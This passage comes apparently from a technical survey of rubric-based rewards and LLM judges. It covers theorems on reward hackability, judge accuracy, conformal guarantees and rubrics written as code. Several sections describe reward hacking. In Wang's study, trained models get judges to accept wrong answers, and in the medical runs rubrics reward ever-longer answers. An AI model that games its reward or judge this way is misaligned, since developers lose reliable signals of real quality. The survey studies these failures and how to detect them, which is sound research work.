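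Gupta and colleagues also support their method with a theorem that a rubric of n relevant criteria predicts the true reward better than one of n criteria that includes some irrelevant ones. This is false as stated, so readers have to check a published proof, much as they would an audit. Suppose one rubric has a criterion with a correlation of 0.9 with the true reward and another with no correlation. Its best weighting leaves 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of the variation in the reward unexplained. A second rubric has two independent, relevant criteria, each with a correlation of 0.3, which together leave 82% unexplained. The theorem needs a further assumption, for instance that the two rubrics share their relevant criteria and that the additional ones contribute new information.

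### When a higher score can lower quality

Correlation is not enough to make a rubric safe for training. Even a rubric that ranks every response correctly can reward a change for the worse:

| Response | Rubric score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The rubric ranks the three responses in the right order but undervalues B. A model that always gives B has an average score of 0.5 and an average quality of 0.9. If training changes it to give A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time, its average score rises to 0.6 while its average quality falls to 0.6.

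Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that when a model may mix its behaviour in any proportions, two rewards can be unhackable only if one is constant or they are the same reward on different scales. Expected reward is linear in how often each behaviour occurs, so if two rewards disagree about the relative value of three behaviours, some change in the mixture will raise one reward and lower the other. A rubric's weights would have to get every such trade-off right, and rubric writers usually choose weights by judgment.

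Skalse and colleagues show that keeping only the essential criteria, or ignoring fine distinctions between similar responses, usually doesn't make a rubric unhackable either. Unhackable rubrics are easier to find when the model is limited to a finite set of policies. The rubric above would be unhackable if the model had to give always A, always B or always C. However, language models sample their answers, and training shifts the probabilities gradually, so their policies aren't limited in this way.

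This standard is very strict, because a single harmful change makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never produce that change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a weaker definition. It considers proxies that correlate with the true reward on a base model's responses, and calls such a proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it has lower true quality than the base model.

Suppose the base model gives A, B and C with probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%, for an average quality of 0.82. The policy that maximises the rubric score always gives A, with a quality of 1.0, so the rubric is not hackable in this sense. Training that stopped at the 60–40 mixture would still count as reward hacking, because average quality would have fallen from 0.82 to 0.6.

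Positive theorems are easier to prove under the weaker definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves one for its own method of correcting a reward. But applying the definition to a real rubric requires measuring true quality. The medical model that lost to its untrained version when judges compared them without the rubric would count as hacking only if those judges are right.

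### Predicting which rubric trains the better model

Developers often need to know which of two rubrics would produce the better model, but training a model on each is too expensive to do for every proposed revision. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Rubrics on Trial* that, under certain conditions, developers can get the answer from the untrained model's responses.

Let μ(r) be the average quality of responses after training on rubric r. Let μ̂(r) be the average quality of only those untrained responses that already meet every criterion in r. The theorem states that the two are equal, so comparing μ̂ for two rubrics gives the same ranking as training on both. It has four assumptions:

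- The untrained model sometimes meets the whole rubric.
- The trained model always meets it.
- Of all the models that always meet it, the trained one has changed least from the untrained one.
- The measure of quality, g, does not depend on which rubric served as the reward.

"Changed least" refers to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

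$$D(q\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Here π is the untrained model, and q is any candidate for the trained one. Let S be the set of responses that meet the rubric. If q gives only responses in S, its divergence splits into two parts:

$$D(q\,\|\,\pi)=D\big(q\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid S)\big)-\log \pi(S)$$

The last term is the same for every q. The first term is never negative and is zero only when q equals π(·|S), the untrained model restricted to responses that meet the rubric. The trained model is therefore this restricted model, and its average quality is μ̂(r) by definition.

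In the following example, the untrained model gives three kinds of response. The middle columns show how often the model gives each one before and after training on two rubrics.

| Response | Quality g | Before training | Rubric: correct | Rubric: correct and cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with citations | 0.9 | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| Correct, without citations | 0.6 | 30% | 60% | 0% |
| Wrong | 0.2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
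| Average quality | | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

Training on "correct" removes the wrong answers and keeps the original 2 to 3 ratio between the two kinds of correct answer, which gives a 40–60 split. A 50–50 split would also always be correct, but it diverges more from the untrained model (0.714, compared with 0.693). Under the theorem, the rubric that requires citations does better, by 0.90 to 0.72.

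Now suppose the citations are invented and the true quality of the cited answers is only 0.5. The averages become 0.56 for "correct" and 0.50 for "correct and cited", so the ranking reverses. The theorem holds in both cases because it is true for any measure of quality. A developer whose judge overrates answers with citations would use 0.9 instead of 0.5 and pick the wrong rubric without making any mathematical error.

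The assumption of least change also excludes much of what goes wrong in training. If 1% of the responses that pass the rubric do so by a trick, a model that changes as little as possible would still use the trick 1% of the time after training. In the medical run with the weak judge, however, a growing share of new credits was undeserved.

### Models that only partly meet the rubric

Yang and colleagues extend the result to models that meet the rubric only part of the time. They assume that training changes the model as little as possible while making it meet the rubric with at least some probability α, which is the same for both rubrics. If p is the untrained model's probability of meeting rubric r, and ḡ is its average quality, then whenever α is above p,

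$$\mu(r)-\bar g=\frac{\alpha-p}{1-p}\,\big(\hat\mu(r)-\bar g\big)$$

With α at 80%, the original example gives an average quality of 0.62 for "correct" and 0.79 for "correct and cited", so "correct and cited" still ranks higher. In general, a new rubric that ranks higher than the old one when untrained responses are compared also ranks higher when trained models are compared, as long as three conditions hold. The untrained model must meet the new rubric no more often than the old one, responses that meet the old rubric must be at least as good as average, and α must exceed the untrained model's chance of meeting the new rubric.

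The shared α matters a great deal because a demanding rubric is harder to learn. Suppose a model trained on the simple rubric gives correct answers 95% of the time, but one trained on the stricter rubric gives correct answers with citations only 30% of the time. Average quality is then 0.69 for the simple rubric and 0.52 for the stricter one, even if the citations are real. The proof does not cover this case, and a developer can't know how well a model will learn each rubric without training the model on it.

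### From the theorem to a working method

The Rubrics on Trial method builds a rubric for each question by proposing one new criterion at a time or splitting an old one. Among responses that meet the existing rubric, let p be the share that also meet a new criterion, and let Δ be how much better those responses are on average than the rest. By the theorem, adding the criterion raises μ̂ by (1 − p)Δ, so the developer needs to know only whether Δ is positive. In the citation example, μ̂ rises by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, from 0.72 to 0.90.

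To estimate this, the method has a language model write one response that meets the new criterion, then edit it as little as possible so that it no longer does. In another call, the model picks the better version. The theorem compares average responses of each kind, and an edited response may not be typical, so the method departs from the theorem here.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question about which of several numbers is prime. The proposed criterion requires at least two reasoning steps. Editing a good answer to break this rule removes its whole explanation and leaves only "Answer: (C)". The comparison therefore favours the criterion, even though a one-step explanation would have been just as good.

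The method therefore adds a second test. The model writes the best answer it can that breaks the proposed criterion, then edits that answer to comply. The criterion enters the rubric only if the compliant version wins both comparisons. This solves the problem with the prime number question, but the theorem doesn't cover the new test, and the two can give different results. Suppose every answer that meets a criterion is excellent, while half of those that break it are excellent and half are poor. The theorem supports including the criterion because answers that meet it are better on average, but the criterion fails the second test because the best answer that breaks it is just as good.

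### Why the method still needed testing

Because the theorem doesn't cover the method as built, Yang and colleagues tested it empirically. In one test, Gemini 3.1 Pro added a plausible but harmful criterion to 200 rubrics from each of three benchmarks. Two other models then tried to identify the better rubric in each pair of original and altered versions, either by reading the two rubrics or by comparing responses written to satisfy them. The table shows how often they were right, with half credit for ties.

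| Model and method | RubricBench | HealthBench | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reading rubrics | 72% | 40% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, comparing responses | 84% | 91% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reading rubrics | 36% | 15% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, comparing responses | 77% | 76% | 65% |

Judging the rubrics by reading them was less accurate than guessing in five of the six tests, perhaps because the added criterion made the damaged rubric look more thorough. Comparing responses worked much better. But the longer rubric was the worse one in every pair, so a method that rejected every new criterion would have scored 100%. The test therefore shows that the method can reject bad criteria, but doesn't show whether it would accept good ones.

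The ablations provide some of the missing evidence. Yang and colleagues used rubrics from each version of the method to choose between the two responses in each pair, and averaged the accuracy over nine sets of pairs.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rubric written in one pass | 71.07% |
| Single revision round | 73.41% |
| Repeated revision, comparing the text of rubrics | 74.28% |
| Repeated revision, first test only | 76.11% |
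| Repeated revision, second test only | 77.25% |
| Full method | 79.24% |

How much each part of the method helps had to be measured, because it can't be derived from the proof. Limiting the method to a single revision round lowered performance by 5.83 points. Removing the first test, which is closer to the theorem, lowered it by 1.99 points, and removing the second, which the theorem doesn't cover, lowered it by 3.13.

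On JudgeBench's coding questions, the full method scored 68.49%, slightly below both versions that used only one of the tests. Yang and colleagues note that the model comparing responses may misjudge work it cannot verify, such as complex code, and suggest running the code instead.

In another experiment, three small models trained on about 2,000 real user requests got the best result on 13 of 15 measures when trained with rubrics from the full method, compared with rubrics from four other methods. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, rose by 19.3 points, or 9.5 points after adjusting for response length. About half of the improvement may therefore reflect longer answers, even though the comparison model was told not to reward length for its own sake.

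### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Theorems can also describe how a rubric's mistakes affect training. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study AI agents that fix software bugs. Finishing and testing each attempt is slow, so they stop each attempt after 40 steps and score it with a rubric. They ask when training on these scores would resemble training on the test results.

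If the developer only wants to pick the most promising attempts, the rubric just has to rank them correctly. Training also depends on the gaps between scores, as in the example where a correct ranking still rewarded a change for the worse. Yao and colleagues therefore state a stronger condition for training. It concerns the update, the change to the model that a group of attempts at one task would cause. The update based on rubric scores may differ from the one based on test results, but the differences must average to zero across tasks and have limited size. If they do, then for a batch of B independently sampled groups,

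$$\Pr\!\left(\text{relative error}\le\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{B\,\delta}}\right)\ge 1-\delta$$

Here ε is the typical error in one group's update relative to the size of the correct update, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. With ε at 0.5 and δ at 5%, the bound is 2.24 for one group, 0.56 for 16 groups and 0.056 for 1,600. The training runs used 16 groups per batch, so the guarantee for a single batch would be loose.

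It is also weaker than it looks, because it measures the error against the typical update from a single group. If different tasks require updates in different directions, the correct updates also partly cancel, and the error may shrink much less relative to the step the model actually takes.

The requirement that errors average to zero matters most. Suppose the correct update is 1 for every group, and the rubric adds or subtracts 0.5 at random. Over 100 groups, the typical error in the average falls to 0.05. If the rubric adds 0.5 every time because it always gives too much credit to long answers, the error in the average stays at 0.5 however many groups are averaged. Yao and colleagues make the same point, and add that a high rate of agreement between the rubric and the tests doesn't rule out such a bias.

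In their experiment, the rubric agreed with the tests on 60.9% of 21,938 pairs of attempts whose test results differed. Even so, the model trained on rubric scores solved 51.6% of new tasks, compared with 49.7% for a model trained on test results. This could be because most of the rubric's errors were unsystematic, or because the rubric credited useful steps that the tests miss. The difference between the two models could also be chance, since the confidence intervals don't include variation between training runs.

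The rubrics also depended on the tests. A stronger model wrote them after seeing the test results of earlier attempts at the same training tasks, and a search then adjusted their weights to match those results. Even a rubric that agreed perfectly with the tests would only be as good as the tests, which came from SWE-bench Verified and are sometimes faulty.

### A bound that takes the rubric as the ideal

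*Experience is the Best Teacher* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method called HeRL. It takes the model's highest-scoring imperfect responses, shows the model which criteria they failed and asks for revisions. Training then uses the best revision alongside the original responses. In a test on 500 HealthBench questions, the method found successful responses more often than ordinary sampling with the same number of attempts.

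To explain why the method works, Zhang and colleagues compare two gradients, the directions in which training would change the model. One uses the actual rubric score. The other uses an "ideal" reward in which every response meets every criterion. They prove that

$$\|g_{\text{ideal}}-g_{\text{actual}}\|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\log\pi\|^2}\times(\text{weight of unmet criteria})$$

The first factor on the right measures how sensitive the model's probabilities are to changes in its parameters. Meeting more criteria shrinks the second factor, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that this makes the gradient more reliable.

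That conclusion doesn't follow, because the ideal reward is the same for every response, and a constant reward produces a gradient of zero. Suppose a model with one adjustable parameter gives two responses equally often, and they earn 8 and 4 points out of 10. The actual gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 × (8 − 4), or 1, towards the better response. The ideal gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 × (10 − 10), or 0. The gap between the two gradients is therefore the entire learning signal. So the inequality limits the size of the update, which shrinks as the model gets closer to meeting every criterion.

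The bound also assumes that meeting the whole rubric is ideal. One of the published examples asks for 150 to 200 words comparing piano chords in house music and electronic dance music, with a heading for each genre. The original answer met six of seven criteria, according to the judge, and was too short. The revision added two general sentences about synthesizers and mood, and its score rose from 0.857 to 1, so by the proof's standard it can't be improved. But it reaches 150 words only if its table is counted, and its only genre headings are the table's row labels.

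### Errors among the best responses

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues show theoretically that errors among the highest-scoring responses do the most damage. Their result concerns the trade-off between how often a trained model beats its original version and how far it has to move from that version, measured in KL divergence, to do so.

Suppose a developer samples 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest rubric score. If the rubric ranks everything correctly, the chosen response comes from the best tenth of all responses 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). It comes from the worse half only if all 16 samples do, which happens once in 65,536 times. A rubric that scrambled the order within the worse half would do almost no harm, while one that scrambled the best tenth could affect up to 81% of choices. Both faults could look equally serious in an audit that gives every response the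 same weight.

This result applies to any reward, including a rubric. In their survey, Chen and colleagues use it as a reason to prefer rubrics to single-number reward models. They also use it to identify a limit of rubrics, since yes-or-no criteria separate poor answers from acceptable ones more easily than good answers from excellent ones.

Zhang and colleagues' solution is to build rubrics from strong responses that don't come from the model being trained. They expect such rubrics to remain accurate on new responses because the criteria are designed to ignore irrelevant features. The theory doesn't establish that people and models actually write such criteria, and the medical rubrics that encouraged ever longer answers are a reason to doubt it.

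## Statistical guarantees on a judge's agreement with people

Most theorems about rubrics take the judge's verdicts as given, but judges make mistakes. People can measure how often by marking the same responses themselves. With enough of these human labels, statisticians can prove guarantees about verdicts that nobody has checked.

### How often judges misread a criterion

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a test of how well models judge single criteria. Each of its 2,458 cases pairs one criterion with a long research report or with the record of an AI agent's work on a software project. Two groups of people independently labelled every case and agreed on 90.4%. The researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

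The table gives the balanced accuracy of some of the 18 models tested. Guessing would score 50.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human annotators, average of the two groups | 94.5 | 90.5 |

In one case, the criterion forbade the assistant from quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. A user asked for a secret key, and the assistant refused, citing a confidential rule. The judge credited the refusal but missed that the assistant had disclosed the rule by citing it.

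The best judges came close to the human annotators. The comparison slightly favours the annotators, because any mistake that both groups made became the official label. Peng and colleagues also removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to check, so judges may make more errors on ordinary rubrics.

Judging several criteria in one call saves money, but it can make the judge much less accurate. On a fifth of the benchmark, GLM-5.1 lost 4.9 points when it judged two coding criteria at once and 35.4 points when it judged five. For research reports, which are much shorter, the changes across six judges ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3.

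Asking a judge three times and taking the majority verdict raised coding scores by 0.4 to 3.3 points and hardly changed research scores. Voting reduces random errors, but it makes a judge that is usually wrong about a criterion wrong more often. If a judge gets a criterion right 80% of the time, a majority of nine independent votes is right 98% of the time, but if the judge is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 10% of the time. With nine votes, GPT-OSS-120B's coding score fell by 3.6 points.

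### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses human labels to provide a guarantee that does not depend on the judge being accurate. Suppose people and a judge both score summaries from 1 to 5, and a developer wants to know what score people would give a new summary.

1. People mark 99 summaries that the judge has also marked. These are the calibration cases.
2. The developer computes an error score for each one, the distance between the two marks.
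3. The developer sorts the 99 error scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new summary, the method returns every mark within the cut-off of the judge's mark.

In general, with n calibration cases and an accepted miss rate of α, the cut-off q and the set of marks C are

$$q=\text{the }\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil\text{-th smallest error},\qquad C=\{y:\ |\hat y-y|\le q\}$$

where ŷ is the judge's mark. Here (99 + 1) × 0.9 is 90.

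Suppose the judge's mark matches the human mark on 60 of the 99 summaries, is off by one on 33 and is off by two on 6. The cut-off is then 1, and a mark of 4 from the judge becomes the set 3, 4, 5. If the judge were off by two on 14 summaries instead of 6, the cut-off would be 2 and the set would be 2, 3, 4, 5.

The proof uses the rank of the new summary's error among all 100 summaries. If the new summary comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the human mark whenever that rank is 90 or lower, which happens 90% of the time. Ties can only raise this probability.

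The argument assumes only that the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. For any one set of 99, the true rate typically differs from 90% by about 3 points.

The same step can calibrate a panel of judges. Liu (2026), in *Robust Conformal Consensus*, averages the intervals from several judges and then calibrates the result on fresh labels. The paper's introduction to the method mistakenly uses the 90th *largest* error instead of the 90th smallest, though the later proof uses the correct one. With 99 cases, the mistake would reduce coverage to only about 10% of human marks.

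### A valid guarantee can say almost nothing

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) applied the method to four judges and four criteria, using 240 machine-written summaries of news articles. Coverage ranged from 92.8% to 100%, so all 16 combinations of judge and criterion met the 90% target. The table shows the average number of marks in the set, out of five.

| Judge | Relevance | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency |
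|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.82 | 3.04 | 4.97 | 4.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.99 | 3.62 | 4.48 | 4.76 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 3.06 | 4.47 | 4.98 | 4.99 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.17 | 4.51 | 4.76 | 4.99 |

A set of all five marks always contains the right one, even without a judge, so the guarantee for fluency holds but is nearly useless. Even the best result, a set of 2.82 marks for relevance, often can't separate a mediocre summary from a good one.

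The wide fluency sets require a cut-off of at least 2, so the judges must have differed from people by two marks or more on at least a tenth of the summaries. Gupta and Kumar attribute the width to the summaries all being fluent, which leaves the judge little to distinguish, but this can't be the whole explanation. If people gave nearly every summary a 5, a judge that always answered 5 would have a cut-off of 0 and return a single mark.

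They also propose using the size of the set as a warning that a summary is hard to judge. Across all judges and criteria, larger sets went with larger errors (correlation 0.58), but within one criterion the correlation was much weaker, from −0.01 for relevance to 0.34 for consistency. Each judge has one cut-off per criterion, so the size varies mainly because the scale stops at 1 and 5. With a cut-off of 2, a mark of 5 gives three labels and a mark of 3 gives all five, whatever the summary contains.

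More elaborate methods let the interval's width vary from case to case. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested seven of them on four sets of reasoning answers marked by GPT-4o mini. Only two methods reached 90% coverage on all four sets, and their intervals were 2.87 to 3.91 points wide on a scale that spans 4 points. Another method reached only 69% to 79% coverage. The calibration and test cases were random halves of the same data, so exchangeability held. A shortfall that large suggests the method as run broke some other condition of the proof, perhaps by fitting its model to the calibration cases.

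### Judges that abstain

A judge can decline to answer when it is unsure. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) introduced a version of this with a guarantee for choosing the better of two responses. The judge gives a verdict only if its confidence exceeds a threshold set using human labels. The method starts with a very high threshold and lowers it as long as a statistical upper bound on the judge's disagreement with people stays below the target.

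The bound matters because the observed disagreement rate can fall below the true rate by chance. Suppose a threshold accepts 300 calibration cases and people disagree with 25 of the verdicts, or 8.3%. The 90% upper bound is about 11%, so the threshold does not meet a 10% target.

On pairs of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the method decided 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random trials. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever the model gave it a probability of at least 90% decided 89.6% of cases but met the target in only 42% of trials.

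A weak judge can have the same guarantee as a strong one, but it abstains more often. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) set a limit of 10% wrong verdicts. Under that limit, Qwen2.5-7B decided 24.6% of comparisons on one benchmark, and Qwen2.5-32B decided 98.3% on an easier one.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, extend the idea to choosing the best of several responses. With ten candidates, a judge spreads its probability thinly, and its confidence becomes a poor guide to whether people would agree. Their method therefore has two stages. Conformal prediction first produces a shortlist, for example the judge's top three, that contains the human favourite with probability at least 1 − α. The judge then picks one response from the shortlist, but only if its lead over the runner-up, Δ, reaches a calibrated threshold λ*. With probability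 at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration cases,

$$\Pr\big(\text{judge's pick}=\text{human favourite}\ \big|\ \Delta\ge\lambda^*\big)\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)(1-\alpha)$$

where ε is the accepted error rate when the favourite is on the shortlist. With ε, α and δ all at 10%, the guarantee is at least 81% agreement, and it may fail for one calibration set in ten.

The theorem assumes exchangeable cases and a single human favourite for each question. It also assumes that the shortlist omits the favourite no more often in accepted cases than across all cases, which Li and colleagues checked on data but did not prove. Suppose the shortlist omits the favourite 10% of the time, the judge accepts half of all cases, and all the omissions are among the accepted cases. The shortlist then omits the favourite in 20% of accepted cases, and the guarantee drops from 81% to 72%.

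The table gives ranges over four datasets with ten candidates per question.

| Judge | Agreement without abstaining | Cases decided | Agreement on decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 31–40% | 40–49% | 85–87% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 48–54% | 58–66% | 87–89% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54–60% | 64–72% | 88–90% |

Agreement exceeded 81% in more than 93% of trials for every judge and dataset, but abstaining can't account for all of the improvement. On one dataset, GPT-OSS-120B decided 70% of cases and agreed with people on 89% of those, or 62% of all cases, compared with only 58% of all cases without abstaining. Either the second stage also changed some picks for the better, or the figures contain an error.

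### From one verdict to a rubric score

These methods mostly concern choices between responses, whereas a rubric needs a yes or no on each criterion. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) comes closer because its judge decides whether a single answer is correct. If the judge's confidence is low, it searches the web, and if its confidence is still low, it abstains. The method bounds the error rate among the verdicts the judge gives.

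A guarantee for each verdict becomes weaker when a score combines many verdicts. If each of ten verdicts is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. If the errors may be related in any way, the guarantee is only that all ten are right at least 50% of the time. When the judge abstains on some criteria, the total also has gaps. Dropping those criteria tends to remove the hard ones, while counting them as unmet penalises the response for the judge's uncertainty.

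Averages over many responses are easier to certify. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small set of human labels to estimate the rates at which a judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects responses, then accounts for both when testing whether a model meets a standard.

### What the labels can certify

Conformal methods certify that a judge agrees with human labels on average, for cases drawn the same way as the calibration cases. This average can hide a serious weakness on one type of case. For example, if a fifth of questions are emergencies and the method covers half of the emergencies and all of the other questions, its overall coverage is still 90%.

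Agreement with the labels is also only as useful as the question the annotators answered. Peng and colleagues told theirs to decide whether an output met one criterion, not to score its overall quality. That is the right instruction for testing a judge, but it doesn't test the criterion itself. If doctors and a judge both follow the haemophilia rubric and credit a response that mentions fluids only to call them unnecessary, they agree perfectly and the guarantee still holds.

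If people are asked for an overall preference instead, their answers reflect whatever influences their preferences, possibly including length. The lawyers, for example, changed their choices when the weaker drafts grew longer. The choice of labellers also matters. Physicians often disagree about HealthBench verdicts, so a judge that reliably agrees with one panel might often disagree with another.

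### Training breaks the assumption

Exchangeability fails when a model trains against the judge, because training increases the share of responses that the judge overrates. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured the effect on school mathematics problems with known answers. The judge saw each solution but not the answer key. Before training, Wang set a threshold at which the judge accepted 80% of correct solutions, then kept it fixed. The table shows the results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

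| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Accuracy on new problems, before and at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% → 33% |

A larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted its solution. If a developer had certified before training that the 3B judge accepted at most 30% of wrong answers, that bound would have been correct at the time but far too low 100 steps later.

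Wang trained these small models without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. But the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues showed a similar pattern on real rubrics, where a growing share of the credit the weaker judge awarded was undeserved.

When the cases change, coverage can fall by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of old and new cases, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. If that distance is 0.03, coverage of 90% can't drop below 87%. But in Wang's runs with the 3B judge and the smaller model, the KL divergence from the starting model had reached 5.0 to 7.3 by the time hacking was clearly under way. A divergence of 5 allows a total variation distance of up to 0.997, so coverage could fall by almost any amount within this limit.

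### Recalibrating and watching for shift

The natural response is to recalibrate as the model changes. *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) does this during training, using fresh answers from the current model to reset thresholds that control how many responses it generates per question. Its tasks have answer keys or software tests, so new labels take almost no effort, but for a rubric, people have to supply them. RuVerBench took about 500 hours of labelling, or 12 minutes per case. At that rate, 99 new labels would take about 20 hours, and repeating the labelling every 25 steps of a 450-step run would take about 360 hours.

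Even then, the guarantee lapses between calibrations. *Coverage You Can Steer* (2026), a paper on automated design of neural networks, notes that periodic recalibration lags behind the drift and describes an alternative called adaptive conformal inference. This method widens the prediction set after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success. Over a long run, it achieves the target coverage for any sequence of cases, even one an adversary picks. But it needs the true label after every case it learns from, and it doesn't guarantee that coverage over any particular stretch of training.

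Another approach reuses the old labels and gives more weight to cases that resemble the new ones. In an experiment on predicting robot movements, *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) reports that coverage fell from 90.2% to 55.0% under the largest shift, and that reweighting recovered 35.9 points but widened the intervals. The weights depend on how much more likely each case has become, which *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes as difficult to evaluate in practice for complex data. This is hard for language because a new model may write responses that the old one almost never produced. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) reweighted old responses to compare chatbots and ranked pairs correctly only 47% of the time.

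Landesberg and Narayan had more success with monitoring. They calibrated a judge on labelled responses from one chatbot, then used a small labelled sample from each new chatbot to test whether the calibrated scores were still right on average. Three variants passed the test, but a deliberately unhelpful one failed. When a chatbot fails, they advise developers to recalibrate or to make no claim about its absolute quality. The labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment doesn't show agreement with people. A test of the average can also miss errors that cancel out.

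Recalibration may also not fully restore a judge's accuracy. *PromptOps* (2026), which repeatedly rewrites a judge's instructions as its cases change, reports that judges improved after each shift but usually did not regain their earlier accuracy.

When a program can check the same rule as the judge, developers can watch for drift without new human labels. *PROBE* (2026) trained a model to provoke AI agents into breaking company policies and used a judge model to help decide when they had. During training, the judge's count of one kind of violation, making a change without the customer's confirmation, rose from 133 to 302. A program that searched the logs for such changes confirmed none of them.

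## Turning criteria into code and formal specifications

Developers can sometimes replace a judge instead of calibrating it, using a program like the one that searched agents' logs for unconfirmed changes. A program gives the same response the same verdict every time, and anyone who can read the code can see why. If the program is simple enough, people can also prove that it meets its specification. But someone first has to translate the criterion into code, and the translation can be wrong.

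### A criterion that suits code and one that resists it

Suppose a rubric requires the total in a sales report to equal the sum of the rows. A first version of the checking program adds every figure in the column except the last and tests whether the sum equals the last figure.

| Figures in the report | Correct verdict | Program's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 200, total 300 | Met | Met |
| 100, 200, total 350 | Not met | Not met |
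| 100, 200, subtotal 300, 50, total 350 | Met | Not met |
| 0.10, 0.20, total 0.30 | Met | Not met |
| 100, total 100, with a sale of 200 left out | Met | Met |

In the third report, the program counts the subtotal as a sale and gets 650. In the fourth, it fails because computers usually store decimals approximately, so 0.1 plus 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3. A programmer can fix both faults by skipping subtotals and allowing a difference of half a cent. One could then prove that the program gives the right verdict on every table with clearly labelled subtotals.

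The proof wouldn't help with the fifth report, which omits most of the sales. The program applies the criterion correctly, but the criterion doesn't cover missing rows, which is a failure of validation rather than verification.

"The tone is tactful" is much harder to translate into code, because nobody can list everything that makes a remark tactless. In *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) had language models turn criteria into Python programs. One program for rating arguments includes a list of insults such as "idiot", "liar" and "corrupt". A test of tact based only on that list would accept "I expected better from someone your age" and reject a polite statement that a court had found an official corrupt. A program could instead call a language model to assess the tone, but the result would then depend on a model's judgment again.

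### Rubrics as Python programs

Dhole and colleagues tested their programs on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. They used 255 pairs from HealthBench, 94 from ArgQuality (a collection of arguments), and 300 from HelpSteer (a collection of general requests). For each benchmark, three models each wrote one program with no outside libraries, one with two popular language-processing libraries, and one with a wider set of tools, such as readability scores and detectors for medical warning signs. The table shows how often each method picked the better response.

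| Method | HealthBench | ArgQuality | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written criteria, applied by a Qwen3-30B judge | 52% | 76% | 62% |
| Best program without outside libraries | 53% | 82% | 75% |
| Best program with outside libraries | 52% | 91% | 74% |
| Average of all nine programs | 48% | 80% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 choosing without a rubric | 64% | 90% | 79% |

The best programs' scores overstate how well they would do in practice, because they were chosen using the same pairs they were tested on. The average program beat the Qwen judge by about four points on two benchmarks and lost by four on HealthBench. The HealthBench loss is unsurprising, because the criteria were five general qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, and a short program has little medical knowledge to assess them with.

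Outside libraries had mixed effects. They raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6's program on ArgQuality from 76% to 91%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemini 3.5 Flash's program on HelpSteer from 75% to 59%.

The comparison also depends on how the judge scores each criterion. On ArgQuality, the smaller Qwen3-14B was right on only 65% of pairs when it answered yes or no, partly because 17 of the 94 pairs ended in ties, which counted as errors. When it scored from 1 to 10, it was right on 90%, about one pair fewer than the best program. A better scoring format can therefore provide most of the accuracy that code seemed to add.

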